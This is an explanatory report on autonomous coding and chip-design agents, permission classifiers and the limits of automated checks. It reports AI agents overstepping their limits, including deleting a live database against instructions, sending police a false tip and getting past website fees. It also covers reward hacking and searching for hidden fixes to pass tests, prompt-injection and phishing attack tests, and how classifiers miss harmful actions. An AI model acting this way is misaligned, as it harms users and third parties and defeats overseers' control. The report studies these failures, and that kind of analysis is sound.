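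Running thousands of scenarios an hour against real outside services would break their usage limits and could do damage, so StrongDM's team had agents build working imitations of Okta, which manages logins, and of Jira, Slack and three Google services. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the agents read each service's public documentation and wrote a program that behaves like it. The team tested each imitation with the client libraries that programmers already use to connect to the real service, aiming for full compatibility. Other people wrote those libraries for other purposes, so they can expose mistakes that StrongDM's agents wouldn't notice.

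People at StrongDM still define what the system should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter. StrongDM's *Techniques* separates interactive work from work that people have fully specified, and only the second kind is ready for agents to run alone. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on the models. Willison put that at $20,000 a month and found the method much less interesting at that cost.

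### Cadence's "Level 5" chip engineer

Cadence, one of the main suppliers of chip-design software, makes a similar claim for hardware. In *The Rise of the Autonomous Engineer* (2026), it announced that its ChipStack agent had reached "Level 5" autonomy. The agent reads a specification and writes RTL, the code that describes a chip's digital logic. It also plans the verification, writes the tests, runs them and fixes the bugs they reveal. Some checks are simulations, which try particular inputs, and others are formal checks, which try to prove that a property holds for every possible input.

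At Cadence's Level 5, engineers can still watch, guide and interrupt the agent. It brings important design decisions back to them, and they keep the final signoff. On Feng and colleagues' scale, ChipStack would fit better at level 4 than level 5. Cadence had explained its scale the year before in *Understanding Agentic AI and Its Future in Autonomous Design* (2025), which compares Level 5 to a self-driving car whose passenger still chooses the destination and can step in.

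The scope of Level 5 has also narrowed. In May 2025, Cadence (2025) described the goal as one designer building an entire system-on-chip, a complete computer on one piece of silicon. The 2026 announcement covers only the work from specification through verification. Other Cadence agents turn the verified logic into a physical layout, and Cadence did not claim Level 5 for them.

Cadence's evidence is a demonstration in Nvidia's keynote at the Computex trade show and a claim that verification can run more than 40 times faster, taking less than a day instead of five weeks. But the announcement doesn't identify the chip, give the number of times engineers intervened or compare the bugs the agent found with those a human team found. Cadence sells the product. According to Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*, Nvidia, the customer in the demonstration,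 also supplies the models and the secure environment the product runs in. Customers didn't yet have the Level 5 features when Cadence made the announcement, and it planned to offer them to early users in the second half of 2026.

### What the approach depends on

Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* defends working without review, provided that a team knows what it wants and how it will prove that it got it. The company's business is modernising old software, where both conditions are easier to meet than usual because the old program's behaviour shows what the new one should do. A new product has no such reference, so its team has to find another way to check that it does what people want.

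The software factories have turned many requirements into checks, such as a start-up time or a rule about which parts may depend on others, but they haven't shown how much those checks leave out. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used Lopopolo's product, which suggests that it does something useful, but neither Lopopolo nor McCarthy reports how many defects reached users. In chip design, Li concedes that choosing an architecture often isn't a well-defined problem, though choosing transistor sizes is. Li also points out that engineers must calibrate even physical simulators against measurements from real chips.

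Some of what people want from code can only be checked over time, such as whether the next agent or engineer can still change it in three years. According to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, Dex Horthy, the head of HumanLayer, argues that no amount of work on the harness will make software factories succeed at scale. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the structure of a fully agent-written system will hold together over years, which five months of results can't show.

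OpenAI's team has met the condition that failures can be undone most convincingly, at least for its own product. Its agents merged changes quickly because a later change could usually correct a bad one. The product was an internal beta, the merged code didn't go straight to users, and a person tried the application before each release. Lopopolo says that merging with so few barriers would be irresponsible where changes come more slowly, and warns against assuming that the method works on existing code.

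StrongDM's position is harder, because its product controls access. A team can withdraw faulty code in minutes but can't recover a document that the wrong person has already copied. The simulated services let the agents make such mistakes harmlessly before release, but can't undo one made afterwards. A chip is easy to change until the factory makes it and very expensive to change later. Cadence uses its agent for the early, reversible part of the work and keeps engineers for the signoff.

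The case for autonomy is weakest when the verification shares the agent's blind spots. Stanford Law School objects that StrongDM's method is circular, because one language model judges what another has written and both may miss the same thing. As a made-up example, suppose an agent gets 5 changes in 100 wrong and a reviewing agent misses a fifth of them. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's, 1 bad change gets through per 100. Now suppose that 3 of the 5 errors come from a vague request that both agents misread in the same way. The reviewer passes all 3 and misses a fifth of the other 2, so 3.4 get through. A second reviewer of the same kind would only reduce that to about 3.1.

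StrongDM has gone furthest in making its checks independent, by hiding scenarios from the agent that writes the code and by testing its imitations against other people's libraries. OpenAI's team relies more on Codex to review Codex, although its linters and timing measurements give the same results whichever model wrote the code. Cadence's simulators and formal tools also don't share a language model's tendencies. But ChipStack derives both the design and its tests from one reading of the specification, so a misreading can affect both, as in the like-button example.

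## The case for setting autonomy by risk, and how permission systems do it

People who hold the middle position want agents to go ahead alone where a mistake would be minor and easy to undo, and to wait for a person where it would be serious or permanent. An agent that edits a file on its own branch can do little harm, because anyone can restore the old version, but one that deletes a customer database may do harm that nobody can repair.

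An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced the clearest statement of this view. Under its principle of human oversight, people should make decisions at points they have fixed in advance, according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is, because nobody can approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. Between those points, people can watch the agent, review its actions in batches or have other AI systems help. They can require fewer approvals as the agent proves reliable. Singapore's own guidance for companies lists four occasions for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries the user has set.

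The reasoning comes down to a comparison of costs. Asking a person is worthwhile when

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake × chance that the person catches it > cost of asking

As a made-up example, suppose an agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong, a reviewer catches half of the mistakes, and each approval takes a dollar of an engineer's time. Asking for approval prevents $25 of damage on average if a command could destroy $50,000 of data, but only half a cent if an edit would cost $10 to reverse. However, somebody has to estimate the error rate and the possible damage before the action happens, and reviewers catch fewer mistakes if they have to approve so much that they stop reading.

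### How a permission system decides

Coding agents started with approval prompts, which show the user a command before it runs and let them allow or refuse it. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they probably give plans more thought than single commands. Allow lists, sandboxes and classifiers all reduce the number of prompts.

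Allow and deny lists set which commands an agent may always run and which it may never run. A team might allow its test program and forbid commands that delete whole folders. Such rules can be much broader than they look. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do anything a Python program can do.

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, for example to one folder with no network connection. This helps when a harmful request looks legitimate, because the limits don't depend on anyone judging whether an action is wise. InfoQ (2026) reports a test in which a phishing attack led an Anthropic employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to send cloud credentials to an outsider. Claude did it in 24 of 25 attempts. A block on outgoing connections would have stopped the theft no matter who gave the instruction. But somebody must configure the sandbox for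 each new tool, and a lot of ordinary work needs the network.

A classifier is a model that examines an action before it runs and decides whether to let it through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the sequence:

1. Tools that only read, such as a file search, run at once. So does anything the user's own rules allow, except that auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any code run.
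2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because version control can undo them.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. Its first pass is a quick yes or no that leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass objects, the classifier looks at the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision to a person.

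Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" and Claude prepares to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on one laptop, and the deletion would be permanent. The classifier should block this, because its instructions are to treat anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user agrees. Since August 2026, the classifier has also had a category of actions it should never approve, which covers sending code or secrets to outsiders.

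The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed these so that neither a persuasive agent nor a hostile web page could influence the decision. As a result, the classifier may be unable to tell whether a job Claude tries to cancel belongs to the user or to a colleague.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, took a different approach to the same problem. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a classifier that is itself a small agent and can open files before it decides. This lets it make better-informed decisions about commands that run scripts, which may be safe or dangerous depending on the script. But an attacker might have written the files it reads.

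### How many harmful actions get through

Anthropic published error rates when it launched auto mode, and again in August when it made the mode the default on most individual and team plans. It also paid outside firms for some tests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich.

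| Who measured | What they tested | Harmful actions missed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at launch | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| Anthropic, at launch | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% |
| Anthropic and a research vendor, August 2026 | One dangerous command shown to each of 1,053 paid testers | 11% (the testers missed 86.4%) |
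| Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12% at first, 7% after improvements |
| Hong Kong and Zurich researchers | 253 actions that followed from 128 ambiguous requests | 81% |

The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for actions like these could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

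The Hong Kong and Zurich researchers targeted this weakness. They took four routine jobs, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service, and varied how specific the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Many of the risky actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier, as Machine Heart explains. The 81% is therefore partly a result of where Anthropic drew the line between safe and doubtful actions, and a better classifier would not change that part. It also comes from requests written to be unclear, so it is weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

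The comparison with human testers appears to strongly favor auto mode, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including all but 6 of the 143 that the testers caught. Together, the two checks would still have let 110 through. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. An engineer whose database was at stake would probably have looked harder. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but points to the 11% it missed and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

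Willison worries most about prompt injection, where someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts of this kind against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. With every permission check switched off, only 0.09% succeeded, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all of the resistance. A classifier made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when that model ran in Codex with full access, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's own automatic review. OpenAI released a newer version of that review after the test.

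These systems interrupt people much less than prompts do. At launch, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in that mode include at least one interruption. They tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from their colleagues' work and on invented dangerous cases, but don't report what share of harmful actions it missed. Without that figure, a low interruption rate could mean that the classifier is accurate or lenient. Blocking too much is also a problem, and few benchmarks measure it. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) does, using cases where an action looks risky but signed or structured evidence shows that it is safe.

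### How much freedom people give agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude Code worked for a median of 45 seconds before stopping. The longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so users' trust and ambition probably contributed to it along with better models.

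Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which would be a shift from being in the loop to being on the loop.

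Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support that. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions show that users were paying attention, but not that they would stop a harmful command in time, since a deletion can finish before anyone presses the stop key.

Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and asked for approval before acting in 11%. It therefore stopped more often to find out what the user wanted than to get approval, and a permission system based only on danger would not make an agent ask what the user wants.

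In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies built, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Both percentages are rough because Claude classified each call individually, without seeing the rest of the company's system.

More recent figures point to greater freedom for agents. Anthropic reports that by August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The company's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Much of that increase must come simply from removing permission prompts.

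Users relax their approvals as they gain experience, but few measure how often the agent fails at the action they have stopped checking, so this isn't quite the earned autonomy of the Singapore principle. With the formula Pradas-Gómez and colleagues used for jet engine loads, showing that an agent gets a given action right at least 999 times in 1,000 would take nearly 3,000 successes in a row. The count would restart with a new model. A vendor with millions of sessions could collect that evidence for common actions, but a single engineering team usually couldn't.

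Some users set autonomy by risk. Vorwerck interviewed engineers at three Anthropic customers that use auto mode. Chad Kunsman at Gusto, a software company, goes back to checking each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Kai Zhou at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads each of Claude's reviews before a colleague receives it. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

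### Instruction files that tell agents not to ask

Both users and the people who write skills can decide when an agent asks for approval. Skills are reusable written instructions for a type of job, and many agents load them. Anyone can publish a skill, and other people copy it. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub projects. About one in seventeen (some 88,000) contained a line that loosened human oversight, such as an instruction to publish a release without confirmation.

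Sanko and Tian found these lines by searching for phrases such as "without asking". They labelled about 2,100 of the matches by hand, with a language model as second labeller, and trained a program to classify the rest. In the hand-labelled sample, 36.4% of the matching passages tightened oversight and 13.3% loosened it. But 70.1% of the loosening lines applied unconditionally, even though skipping confirmation may be sensible in an automated test environment and dangerous on a live system.

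This pattern conflicts with setting autonomy by risk. Skills that ran shell commands, installed software or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening line, compared with skills that had the same amount of language about oversight. They didn't compensate with more lines that tightened oversight. A few authors also have a lot of influence, since 2.4% of the families of near-identical skills that carry loosening lines account for half of all the copies. Someone who installs a popular skill may therefore adopt a stranger's decision about approvals without noticing.

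The 88,000 is an estimate, because the program found only 61% of the loosening passages in a test set, and 30% of the passages it flagged were false alarms. Sanko and Tian studied only the files' contents, so their results don't show how often agents followed the instructions or did damage as a result.

The effect of an instruction that loosens an approval rule depends on whether software enforces the approval. If the only safeguard is a sentence asking the agent to check first, another sentence can cancel it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules with a gate that blocks forbidden requests whatever the agent decides. The agents sought confirmation before a destructive action in 28 of 45 runs. With the gate in place, they attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all five. Those attempts all came from the same combination of agent and model.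 Two of the three agents made no such attempt, so the experiment can't show what the gate added for them.

### What agents have damaged

A written instruction failed to prevent one of the best-known losses of production data. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects, had deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent told him that the deletion was irreversible, but he got the data back. Despite his instruction, the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. If the system had required his approval before the deletion, he could have refused. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistake during development could no longer reach customers' data.

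Anthropic's internal incident log contains similar cases. Agents deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to agents taking more initiative than the user intended while trying to help. A prompt showing the exact command would have given an attentive engineer reason to stop each action.

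Approval doesn't reliably prevent such losses, though. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People choose their own mode and may use manual approval for riskier work, so the difference doesn't prove that auto mode is safer. Still, serious damage happened in sessions where people had the chance to refuse.

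In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken actions it should not have on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Most of these cases happened in tests that no one was watching. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the main cases.

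| What Claude did | What its task permitted | Would an approval step have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide | Example tasks on random web pages, without logging in or sharing personal information. Nothing ruled out submitting forms | Very likely, since the invented claim was there to read |
| Submitted a real government form | Filling in a practice copy | Only if the person noticed that the form was real |
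| Submitted another form several times | Filling it in and stopping before the last step | Yes, if the system could recognise the last step |
| Obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee | Finding statistics for a researcher | Perhaps, but the requests would have looked like ordinary queries |
| Ran commands on a university's server | Using a public analysis tool | Probably, if the person understood the commands |

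Little was lost in these cases. The police department's systems marked the tip as spam, and no investigator spent time on it. But Claude sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, a delay the department called unacceptable. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic discovered the cases by going back through transcripts. Reading a log afterwards is adequate oversight for a reversible change, but it came too late for a message that had already reached the police. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials responded by requiring AI companies to notify the organisations affected by such incidents.

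Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, moving some of them offline, restricting the tools that fetch web pages, and building software to detect and block similar behaviour. These measures reduce the harm from a mistake without relying on anyone to spot it beforehand. Anthropic didn't add approval prompts, which would have required someone to sit through the tests.

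### When nobody can tell the risk beforehand

Critics of this approach object that risk is often visible only in hindsight. The model that submitted the real government form was supposed to be working on a practice copy. An agent may likewise mistake a live customer database for a test copy, and its permission prompt will then describe a harmless action. The person or classifier reviewing the prompt needs another source of information, such as a label on the database that the agent can't change.

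One reply is to grade the environment by risk before the work starts, since it changes less often than the agent's actions do. If an engineer limits the agent's credentials to test databases, nobody has to judge each query. This works well for files, servers and accounts that somebody has catalogued, but badly where the agent must use live systems, as a web-browsing agent does.

Small risks also add up. If each of 200 actions independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. A reviewer might reasonably approve each action on its own but reject the whole job at those odds.

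Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. An agent might copy a few customer records into a report, save the report in the project folder, and later publish the project. A system that checked each action separately could approve all three, because reading the records may have been part of the job, saving the file is an ordinary edit, and the user may have asked the agent to publish.

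Permission systems partly address this. Anthropic's classifier has access to the earlier actions in a session as well as the current one, and treats a chain of commands as a single action. It also checks whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code there, so it may be able to keep the customer records from being sent at the last step. When one agent hands work to another, the classifier examines the assignment and later the second agent's full history. Some developers want to group actions so that a user can undo them together. These measures work best when the harm happens at a recognisable moment, when something leaves the project or is deleted.

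Design work may have no such moment. Suppose an agent makes ten edits to a bracket, each thinning a wall by 0.1 mm. Every edit is reversible and inside the project folder, so auto mode would allow all ten without running the classifier. The wall ends up 1 mm thinner, and the risk appears only when someone manufactures the part. The missing factor of 1.04 in GKN's jet engine loads would have passed in the same way, because writing a wrong number into a file is no more dangerous to the computer than writing the right one. A permission system can require a person's approval before the files go to the factory, but it can't determine whether the wall is thick enough.

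## Whether passing the checks shows that the work is right

Passing a check shows that the work has the property the check measures. How strongly a pass also suggests that the work is right depends on how often wrong work passes and on what the agent does after a failure. In a repair loop, the agent keeps changing the work until it passes, so the check also determines which version people receive.

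### The repair loop in CADSmith

Barkley and colleagues built *CADSmith*, their system for machine parts, around two such loops, one inside the other. In outline:

```
write a plan from the request, and a script from the plan
repeat, with up to 5 repairs of the shape:
    run the script (60-second limit)
    while it crashes, with up to 3 repairs:
        rewrite it using the error message and run it again
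    if it still crashes: stop without a part
    measure the solid and render three views of it
    if the solid is closed and the judge accepts it: deliver
    otherwise: rewrite the script using the judge's comments
```

The inner loop only checks whether the script crashed. Claude Sonnet writes the scripts, and the outer loop relies on Claude Opus's judgement. Opus also receives its own earlier comments, and if a fault persists, it must recommend a different way of building the part.

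The team tested the system on 100 written requests, each with a hand-scripted reference part. Every final script ran. The judge accepted 88 parts on the first try and the other 12 after one or two repairs. A single call to Claude Sonnet with no plan, documentation or checks produced 95 scripts that ran. The bigger difference was that the single call got a few parts badly wrong. The mean squared distance between the surfaces of the generated and reference parts was 28.37 for the single call and 0.74 for the full system, while the medians were 0.55 and 0.48.

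The loop doesn't fully explain that result, since the full system also had the plan and the documentation, and 88 parts never needed a repair of their shape. A third set-up, which isolates the check better, kept everything except the judge's pictures, and the mean distance on the 25 most complex parts rose from 1.42 to 49.68. Without pictures, the judge often failed to detect that a part with the right volume and outer dimensions was the wrong shape.

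The judge eventually accepted all 100 parts, including some it should have rejected. Two of the complex parts scored only 0.57 and 0.59 on a measure of surface agreement that runs from 0 to 1. A third, the frame of a four-rotor drone, scored 0.963 and passed at the first attempt, although small gaps separated its arms from the hub. The gaps were hard to see from the three fixed angles. Counting the separate bodies in the file would probably have revealed them. *Zero-to-CAD* lists disconnected bodies among the faults to look for, but *CADSmith* had no such rule.

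### What repeated attempts do to errors

Each attempt in a repair loop can end in one of three ways. With probability *r*, the work is right and passes the check. With probability *f*, it is wrong but passes anyway. With probability *c*, it is wrong and fails, and the agent tries again. The three probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose these chances are the same at every attempt, whatever happened before. The agent then reaches a second attempt with probability *c*, a third with probability *c*², and so on. After up to *k* attempts, the share of jobs that end with wrong work delivered is

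f + fc + fc² + … + fc^(k−1) = f(1 − c^k)/(1 − c)

The share delivered right is the same expression with *r* in place of the first *f*. As a made-up example, take r = 0.5, f = 0.1 and c = 0.4:

| Attempts allowed | Delivered right | Delivered wrong | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 70% | 14% | 16% |
| 3 | 78% | 15.6% | 6.4% |
| No limit | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

Most teams would accept 5.6 more bad results per hundred jobs in exchange for 28 more good ones. But one in six of the results that pass is wrong however many attempts the agent gets, because that share is f/(r + f), which doesn't depend on *k*. A team that sees its open failures fall from 40 in a hundred to about 6 may mistake the drop for an improvement in the quality of the results that pass.

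More attempts can't reduce the number of wrong deliveries, even if the agent improves each time, because the loop stops at the first pass and never reopens wrong work that has passed. A better check can reduce the number. If a second check catches half of the false passes, *f* falls to 0.05 and *c* rises to 0.45, and three attempts then deliver 82.6% right and 8.3% wrong. The share of right deliveries also rises, because work that the new check rejects gets another try.

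*Advances in Agentic Computer Graphics* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that draw and model, sorts the available checks into five kinds: the agent's review of its own output, a separate critic, programmed tests, running the result in a simulated environment, and a person. Adding a check reduces false passes only if it catches faults that the existing checks miss. Pictures helped *CADSmith* so much because the judge previously had only numbers and code. Another judge looking at the same three views would probably have missed the gaps in the drone frame too.

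Attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate the chance that a retry passes. The agent can learn from an error message, so a second attempt may be better than the first, but jobs that fail once tend to be the hard ones. After a failure, the agent also knows more about what the check requires, and it can respond by fixing the fault or by changing only what the check measures. If a bracket fails because it weighs more than 200 grams, for example, the quickest repair may be to thin a wall that no check measures.

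Suppose that from the second attempt onward, an attempt is right with probability r = 0.3, wrong but passing with probability f = 0.3, and caught by the check with probability c = 0.4. With up to three attempts, the team then gets right work in 66.8% of jobs and wrong work in 26.8%. The check catches the same share of attempts as before, and the team still gets a result in 93.6% of jobs, so only someone who examined the results by other means would notice the difference.

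### Parts that have to fit together

A loop built on a weak check leaves many errors in place. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many in a benchmark of 106 designs for furniture and other objects, many with several components. For each design, the model receives a description of the object's use and manufacture, plus a graph of its components and how they join. It then writes a script, which goes through five checks. The table gives results for three of the sixteen models.

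| Check | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The script runs and exports a solid | 99.06% | 77.36% | 76.42% |
| Geometry | The solids are closed and don't cut through themselves or each other | 89.62% | 66.04% | 58.49% |
| Structure | The intended components are there | 89.77 | 69.05 | 63.77 |
| Interface | The right components meet in the right kind of joint | 74.22 | 48.64 | 33.02 |
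| Function | A model that looks at the drawings thinks the object would serve its purpose | 86.79% | 51.89% | 43.40% |
| All five | | 57.55% | 34.91% | 23.58% |

The structure and interface figures are average scores out of 100, not percentages of designs. They fall when a design is missing a component or joint, or has an extra one.

GPT-6 Astra's scripts ran for 105 of the 106 designs, and 61 designs passed all five checks. GPT-5.5's scripts ran for 82 designs, of which 37 passed, and the much older GPT-4o's ran for 39, of which 2 passed. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 partly because more of its scripts ran. But the share of running scripts that passed all five checks also rose, from 45% for GPT-5.5 to 58% for GPT-6 Astra, so the shapes improved as well as the code.

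Dong and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra through Codex and the other models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They gave each model a single pass, with no chance to repair its output. The results therefore describe first attempts and are useful for estimating what a repair loop would start with.

If the loop checked only whether the script runs, about 57.5% of GPT-6 Astra's designs would be right (*r*), 41.5% would be wrong but pass (*f*), and only 1% would be sent back for repair (*c*). Adding the geometry check would raise the share sent back to 10.4%. With up to three attempts at the same odds, about 64% of the final designs would be right and 36% wrong. To reduce errors much further, the loop would need the structure and interface checks, which compare the object with a list of components and joints that somebody has to supply. For *MUSE*, a language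 model drafted these lists and human experts corrected them.

The structure check in *MUSE* could fail a sound design that differs from the reference design, because it matches components by position, proportions and number of faces and rejects uncertain matches. Passing the checks also doesn't prove that a design works, because a model judges function from drawings. On 20 sampled designs, the best of three such judges agreed fairly well with human raters (a correlation of 0.84), but nobody had built any of the reference designs.

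The models had particular trouble making parts fit. In joints where the software could measure the clearance, GPT-6 Astra's was off by an average of 0.33 mm. If a designer wants 0.3 mm of play between a tenon and its slot, an error of that size in the wrong direction means the tenon doesn't go in. GPT-5.5's holes were usually close to the right diameter but were too shallow in some designs.

### Code that passes its tests and still isn't fit to merge

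In software, the best comparison is between a project's tests and the judgment of its maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, takes real problems from open-source projects and counts a fix as successful if it passes the tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

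That figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and the comparison treats 68% as a perfect score. Some of their objections to the agents' work were about style or the project's conventions. Others were that the change didn't solve the problem or broke something else, which means the checks had passed faulty work. However, the agents were models from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they couldn't respond to comments and revise their work, as a human contributor would.

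Newer models have faced a stricter test, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, paired its researchers with maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write down what a change must do before the maintainers would merge it. Some requirements are blockers, and a change that misses one scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other requirements it meets.

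Two of the checks go beyond ordinary testing. One limits which files a change may touch and how much it may add. The other runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they must fail. This exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did, but it wouldn't expose a misunderstanding of the task. For example, the agent's test that two clicks on the like button add two likes would fail on the old page, which has no button, and pass on the new one, so the check would accept it.

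Lu and colleagues give an example of working code that a maintainer would refuse. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The warnings look the same on the screen as they would if every line went through the function. But if someone later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each will go to the file, and the rest will still go to the screen. Tests of the program's current behavior can't detect this problem, because that behavior is correct.

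In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger changes and more blockers, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. A change that clears every blocker can still lose points for smaller faults, so these scores are not merge rates, and the share of changes with no blocking fault must be at least as high as the score. Cognition keeps the original tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to examine the grading.

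The second version puts more weight on thoroughness. A request may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a thorough agent fixes both. A test written from the request would pass even if the agent fixed only the part described.

Wrong work can also pass a maintainer's review. In 80% of the *FrontierCode 2.0* tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition reports that its audits often found small errors in the merged versions. One audit found a security hole in code a project was already using.

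Checks also reject good work. A test may require the exact wording of an error message that the request never mentioned. In a repair loop, this mistake wastes an attempt and also sends a correct change back to an agent that must now alter it. Lu and colleagues use a language model to adapt the tests to the names and wording that the agent chose. This saves correct solutions from rejection, but a test that used to be mechanical now depends partly on a model's judgement.

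### Agents that work towards the test

So far, wrong work has passed mostly because the checks happened not to cover the error. StrongDM found that agents also look for gaps in the checks. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the score for a task without doing the task.

The habit probably comes from training. Models learn to code partly by attempting tasks from real projects and receiving a reward when their code passes hidden tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, points out that this reward covers only part of the goal, so training strengthens anything that gets the tests to pass, including finding the answer somewhere instead of working it out.

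Gui ran eight models three times each on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects. The models worked in sealed copies of the projects, with no network connection and no trace of the real fixes. Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway, first in the project's records and then elsewhere on the machine. They usually started searching after trying to solve the task themselves and getting stuck. The two tasks on which no model searched were among the easiest by Gui's measure. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran separately as a baseline, did nothing suspicious except inspect installed packages on one task, where doing so was reasonable.

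None of these attempts could succeed, because the sealed environment had no fix to find. Some of what Gui counted, such as looking through installed libraries, might be ordinary engineering on other tasks. The study included no OpenAI models. Gui also cites an analysis by Cursor of what happens when a fix is available. In most of the tasks it solved, one leading model had found the existing fix rather than derived it, and its score dropped substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web.

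How often agents do this depends heavily on the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges found in 57.1% of verdicts that the submitted solution had exploited one. The rate ranged from 16.3% for one family of tasks to 82.5% for another. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no cases on a set of competition mathematics problems, but its software flagged most runs on another benchmark. These rates are weak evidence about everyday programming, where nobody plants shortcuts.

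Models also differ in how they cheat. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, OpenAI's models rarely cheated, and when they did, they mostly reran the same procedure with different random numbers and kept the best score. This is a small-scale repair loop in which the procedure doesn't improve, but with enough tries, one scores well by luck.

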